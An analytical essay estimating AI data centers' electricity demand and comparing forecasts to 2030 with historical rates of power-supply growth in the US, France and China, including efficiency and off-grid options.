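Nobody meters AI's electricity separately, so Epoch AI estimates it from chips sold by the five largest manufacturers. It multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and everything else in the building. That gives the 30 GW for late 2025, about the peak load of New York State. This figure is for capacity, so average consumption is lower. It may also include chips that are not yet running, because it is based on sales.

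According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, AI data centers needed 0.4 GW in 2020, 4.3 GW in 2023 and about 21 GW in 2025. Over both intervals, their power needs multiplied by about 2.2 each year.

Single sites are growing even faster. Since mid-2024, the record for the largest AI data center, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months. In November 2026, the record holder was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 MW, somewhat more than the average load of San Diego. This record can rise partly because companies concentrate their chips at one site, so it is a poor guide to the national total.

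Most forecasts expect slower growth than the recent trend. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American power industry's research institute, EPRI, projects that AI in the United States will grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, or 58 percent a year. Epoch AI says the projection assumes that the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity. Half of the 30 GW world total is 15 GW, which is three times the study's starting point, a few months after the study appeared. From 15 GW, growth of 27 percent a year would reach 50 GW by the end of 2030.

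In 2025, Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Ostrovsky projects 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, close to the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. RAND, an American research organization, extrapolates from chip supply that AI's power demand could reach as much as 327 GW worldwide by 2030.

### Seven percent of 4,400 TWh

The simplest use of the record multiplies an old growth rate by the size of today's system. American plants generated about 4,429 TWh in 2025:

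0.07 × 4,429 TWh = 310 TWh a year

310 TWh ÷ 8.76 = 35 average gigawatts

Counting rooftop solar panels raises the 2025 total to 4,528 TWh, according to Richter's *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity*. Using that total raises the result to 317 TWh.

American generation grew by an average of about 76 TWh a year between 1970 and 2000. An increase of 310 TWh a year would be about four times that average and almost three times the 110 TWh a year of 1970–73. To produce it with gas alone, developers would have to add about 61 GW of plants every year, as much as they added in 2002, the peak year of the gas boom. With solar alone, they would have to add 147 GW a year.

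| Rate applied to the US system | Growth per year | Added in the first year | Average gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, EIA forecast for 2026 | 2.6% | 115 TWh | 13 |
| France, total generation, 1980–85 | 5.9% | 261 TWh | 30 |
| United States, postwar rule of thumb | 7% | 310 TWh | 35 |
| France, nuclear output, 1979–89 | 8% | 354 TWh | 40 |
| France, nuclear output, 1980–85 | 11% | 487 TWh | 56 |
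| China, total generation, 2002–07 | 15% | 664 TWh | 76 |

The French nuclear rates are shares of total generation. About half of the new output in 1980–85 replaced oil and coal, so the United States would get the full 11 percent as extra supply only if it kept its old plants open. The Chinese rate comes from a system that was much smaller than the US system is now. China added 416 TWh in 2007, its best year of that boom. The same percentage increase in the United States now would be 664 TWh.

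### When demand exceeds new supply

A comparison over several years needs a starting figure for AI's average consumption in the United States. Suppose the country had two-thirds of the world's 30 GW in late 2025 and used it at 80 percent on average:

30 GW × 0.67 × 0.80 = 16 average gigawatts

That is 3.2 percent of the 506 average gigawatts the country generated. With supply growing at a rate g, and AI's consumption doubling every d years, the amounts added after n years are:

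new supply = 506 × ((1 + g)^n − 1)

new AI demand = 16 × (2^(n ÷ d) − 1)

AI will not get all of the new supply, because factories, homes and vehicles also need more electricity. The table shows the number of years from late 2025 until AI's additional demand exceeds its share of new supply. "At once" means demand grows faster than that share from the first day.

| Growth in supply | AI doubles yearly, gets all | Gets half | Gets a quarter | AI doubles every two years, gets all | Gets half | Gets a quarter |
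|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.5 | at once | at once | 4.6 | 1.0 | at once |
| 7% | 3.0 | 1.3 | at once | 9.9 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| 11% | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | over 10 | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.5 | over 10 | over 10 | 8.5 |

If AI's consumption doubles every year, supply growth at China's fastest rate would be enough only until about the end of 2030, even if every new kilowatt-hour went to AI. That is two years longer than at the American postwar rate. If consumption doubles every two years, the American postwar rate would be enough until 2032 if AI received half of the new supply, and until 2035 if it received all of it. How long supply is enough therefore depends more on how fast AI's consumption grows than on which country's historical rate a forecaster chooses. The longest periods in the bottom two rows are unrealistic, since neither France nor China kept up those rates for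 more than about five years.

AI's share of new supply matters about as much as the growth rate, and it can be estimated roughly from recent data. AI data centers in North America had 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2023. If the United States had 15 to 22 GW two years later, AI's average consumption grew by 10 to 16 GW while national generation grew by about 29 GW. AI would then account for between a third and just over half of the increase. The true share is probably toward the low end, because the estimate compares AI's capacity at the end of each year with generation over the whole year.

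The starting figure of 16 average gigawatts may also be too high. All American data centers used 180 TWh in 2024, or 21 average gigawatts, according to *Powering Data* (Kim et al., 2026), and most of that was not for AI. Commercial customers, who include most data centers, buy about 1,450 TWh a year, so the 3.3 percent increase in their purchases in the first half of 2026 comes to only 5 or 6 average gigawatts. A yearly doubling from 16 would have added about twice that much by then. Data centers with their own power plants explain some of the difference, but AI probably either uses less than 80 percent of its rated capacity or has been growing more slowly than chip sales suggest. If the starting figure is 8 average gigawatts, the three years in the 7 percent row become 4.6.

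The results are less dramatic when we work backward from the forecasts. The next table shows how fast total American supply would have to grow for each forecast to come true, taking "by 2030" to mean by the end of that year. The table applies the same two-thirds American share to RAND's worldwide figure.

| Forecast of US AI capacity | Additional average gigawatts | Supply growth if AI gets all | If AI gets half |
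|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, 50 GW by 2030 | 24 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic, 50 GW by 2028 | 24 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Ostrovsky, 100 GW by 2030 | 64 | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| RAND's upper figure, 218 GW by 2030 | 158 | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Yearly doubling, 640 GW by 2030 | 496 | 14.6% | 24.2% |

The present growth rate of about 2.6 percent a year would be enough to meet EPRI's forecast, and even Ostrovsky's 100 GW if AI took nearly all of the growth. If AI took half, reaching 100 GW would require a rate between today's and that of the 1960s. If yearly doubling literally continued, the required rate would be 24 percent a year, which none of the three historical expansions reached.

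CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* also uses history to project demand, basing its scenarios on three earlier booms. It puts their lengths at about two years (dot-com), five years (personal computers) and eight years or more (the second industrial revolution). If AI's power use doubled yearly from the 16 average gigawatts, it would reach 64 after two more years, 512 after five, which is as much as the whole country generates now, and 4,096 after eight. The last figure is doubtful whatever one assumes about how fast power plants can be built. A boom that lasts two or three years could end before the growth rate of supply makes much difference.

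### Spare power and rich customers

Because AI uses a small share of US electricity, it can grow for a while on existing capacity. S&P Global estimates that American power plants have about 70 GW of unused capacity even when supply is tightest. It expects requests from new data centers to reach about 85 GW by 2030, which would take about 100 GW of capacity to serve reliably. That leaves a gap of about 30 GW, and the unused capacity is often outside the regions where companies want to build data centers.

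Suppose AI could use all 70 GW anyway, at 80 percent on average. In the case where supply grows 7 percent a year and AI gets all of the increase, AI's demand, doubling yearly, would then exceed supply after 3.8 years instead of 3.0. Other users could also free 25 average gigawatts by all using 5 percent less electricity. That is more than AI uses now, but only enough for 16 months of yearly doubling. Existing power is valuable if AI's growth is about to slow, but it can't support the present trend for long, because each doubling needs as much new power as AI was already using.

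AI companies can also outbid almost anyone for power. In 2024 Epoch AI put the price of a leading AI chip at about $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs, counting the power for cooling and other equipment. A new gas plant now costs more than $2,000 per kilowatt, so paying for the whole plant would add about 12 percent to what a company spends on chips. Allowing for fuel, carbon capture and cheaper chips, Epoch AI expected power to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030, which it still considered affordable.

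The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A tenth of that would pay for 33 GW of gas plants, more than five times what gas developers planned to add this year. The companies are evidently limited by the supply of turbines rather than by money. A company that bids more can get turbines sooner, but another buyer then waits longer, and the total number of turbines increases only after a manufacturer expands its factory.

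The objection is therefore much stronger over ten years than over three. High prices persuade manufacturers to expand, as they did before the gas boom, and help new technologies find customers. According to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data center companies had signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors by 2026, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. But these agreements don't oblige the companies to buy reactors that are never finished.

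### Flexible and off-grid data centers

A grid built to meet demand on the hottest afternoon has spare capacity at almost every other time. Ostrovsky reports that the existing grid could serve 76 GW of data centers if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent by partly shutting down at peak times. That equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. Latitude Media reports that the Duke University study behind this idea found room for more than 100 GW if customers accept somewhat larger cuts. Lehane says OpenAI designs its data centers to reduce their load this way.

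This is the strongest argument against treating peak capacity as the limit. It is weaker if the limit is energy, since 76 GW of data centers running at 80 percent would still use about 530 TWh a year, 12 percent of American generation. Existing gas and coal plants would have to burn more fuel to supply it, and local lines would have to carry it. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be switching off at peak times if it were easy. An owner who has paid $17,000 per kilowatt for chips also loses far more by switching them off than the electricity is worth, although losing 22 hours matters little if it lets a data center open two years earlier.

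On-site plants avoid the connection queue but not the turbine shortage. xAI opened a 140 MW data center in 122 days with gas turbines on the site. EIA's surveys cover plants with a grid connection, so if plants without one become common, its figures will understate how fast American generation is growing.

The IEA found from satellite images that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage, and it warns that large, rapid swings in AI's power demand can strain their equipment. Some of these projects may never open. Fermi, a startup planning a very large gas plant and AI campus in Texas, lost a third of its market value in one day in December 2025 after a prospective tenant ended a $150 million agreement.

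### Computing abroad

American growth rates limit AI as a whole only if the computing has to be in the United States. The world generates about 31,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 3,500 GW, and data centers of all kinds use about 1.5 percent of it, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Running at 80 percent of capacity, the 30 GW of AI data centers used an average of about 24 GW, or 0.7 percent of the world's generation.

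If world generation grows 3 percent a year and half of the increase goes to AI, AI electricity demand that doubles every year will exceed the new supply after about three years. In the United States, at the present pace of growth, it would exceed the new supply immediately. Access to the whole world's electricity would therefore let the doubling continue for about three more years. In practice, AI companies can use only part of that supply, because they need fast networks, a government they trust and permission to export the chips. Events can also close off a region. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not stop the worldwide expansion of computing but could disrupt investment from the Gulf states.

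Moving computing abroad makes a forecast of AI progress easier to meet, but not a forecast of the American share of it. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's computing clusters in May 2025. CSIS writes about American dominance in AI, so it would count computing that moves to another country as a loss.

### More efficient chips

Computing at the largest data centers has grown faster than their power use. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, compared with ten for power. Converted to yearly growth:

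computing: 2^(12 ÷ 7) = 3.3 times a year

power: 2^(12 ÷ 10) = 2.3 times a year

The ratio is 1.43, so each kilowatt did 43 percent more computing every year. This fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient a year.

Lovins (2025) writes that technical efficiency quadruples roughly each year. He calls future demand "wildly uncertain" and warns that companies and utilities could waste hundreds of billions of dollars on plants nobody needs. He compares the present forecasts with the failed 1999 prediction of computers' electricity use.

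AI's power use has more than doubled every year even as efficiency has improved. That trend already includes the efficiency savings, so a forecaster who subtracts them again counts them twice. Future savings would push power use below the trend only if they came faster than before, or if customers stopped using them to run larger models. That happened to ordinary data centers after 2010, when their consumption stayed flat for years. It could happen again, but so far it hasn't happened to AI.

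Efficiency has a clearer effect on what a power limit means for AI progress. Suppose American supply grows 7 percent a year and AI gets half of the increase. AI's power can then grow about 49 percent a year until late 2030. With chips that improve by 40 percent a year, computing still grows by:

1.49 × 1.40 = 2.1 times a year

If power doubled every year, the figure would be 2.8. The limit slows AI's computing considerably, but it falls well short of stopping it.

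### AI as a builder of power plants

AI might also speed up construction. Lehane says OpenAI is working with American national laboratories to make federal permitting faster and more accurate, and he wants agencies to use AI in environmental reviews. Engineers could use AI to design plants or to study requests to connect to the grid.

How much time AI saves depends on which step takes longest. Suppose a developer waits 55 months for a grid connection and, at the same time, 60 months for a turbine. If AI halves the wait for the connection, the plant opens no earlier. AI would have to help the manufacturer make more turbines, which takes machines, castings and trained workers as well as designs. Even then, a plant that benefits from AI at the planning stage today would open around 2030, too late to affect most of the forecasts above.

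Over a longer period, this is the hardest objection to answer from history. People did the engineering, paperwork and welding in every earlier expansion, so the record has no example of a country where machines did much of that work. But AI that could build power plants quickly would probably be worth running in much larger numbers. Ostrovsky cites modeling by Epoch AI in which transformative economic growth keeps raising the demand for computing well after 2030. Supply and demand would then both grow faster than any historical rate, and we can't tell from the record which would grow more.

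### What a national rate limits

A national growth rate limits the total electricity available to everyone in a country over several years, but it is a poor guide to how much one data center can get. If the power demand of the largest data center kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 33 GW by the end of 2030, nearly five times the capacity of the largest American power plant. Local power lines and plants would prevent that long before the national supply did. Companies can get around a local limit by training one model at several sites. In 2025 Epoch AI worked out how a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers could share a 10 GW training run, although it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

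How tightly the national rate limits AI as a whole depends on how much of the country's electricity AI already uses:

AI's yearly growth = AI's share of new supply × national growth ÷ AI's share of generation

With half of the new supply going to AI, this gives the following rates.

| AI's share of US generation | National growth of 2.6% | National growth of 7% | National growth of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
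| 3.2% (late 2025) | 41% | 109% | 234% |
| 10% | 13% | 35% | 75% |
| 25% | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 50% | 3% | 7% | 15% |

If AI uses 3.2 percent of the country's generation, its power use could double in a year if the national system grew at its postwar pace. At 10 percent, which AI would reach after about one and a half more doublings, the same pace would allow its power use to grow 35 percent a year. At 25 percent, its power use would take more than five years to double, though its computing could still grow about 60 percent a year if chips kept improving at their present rate.
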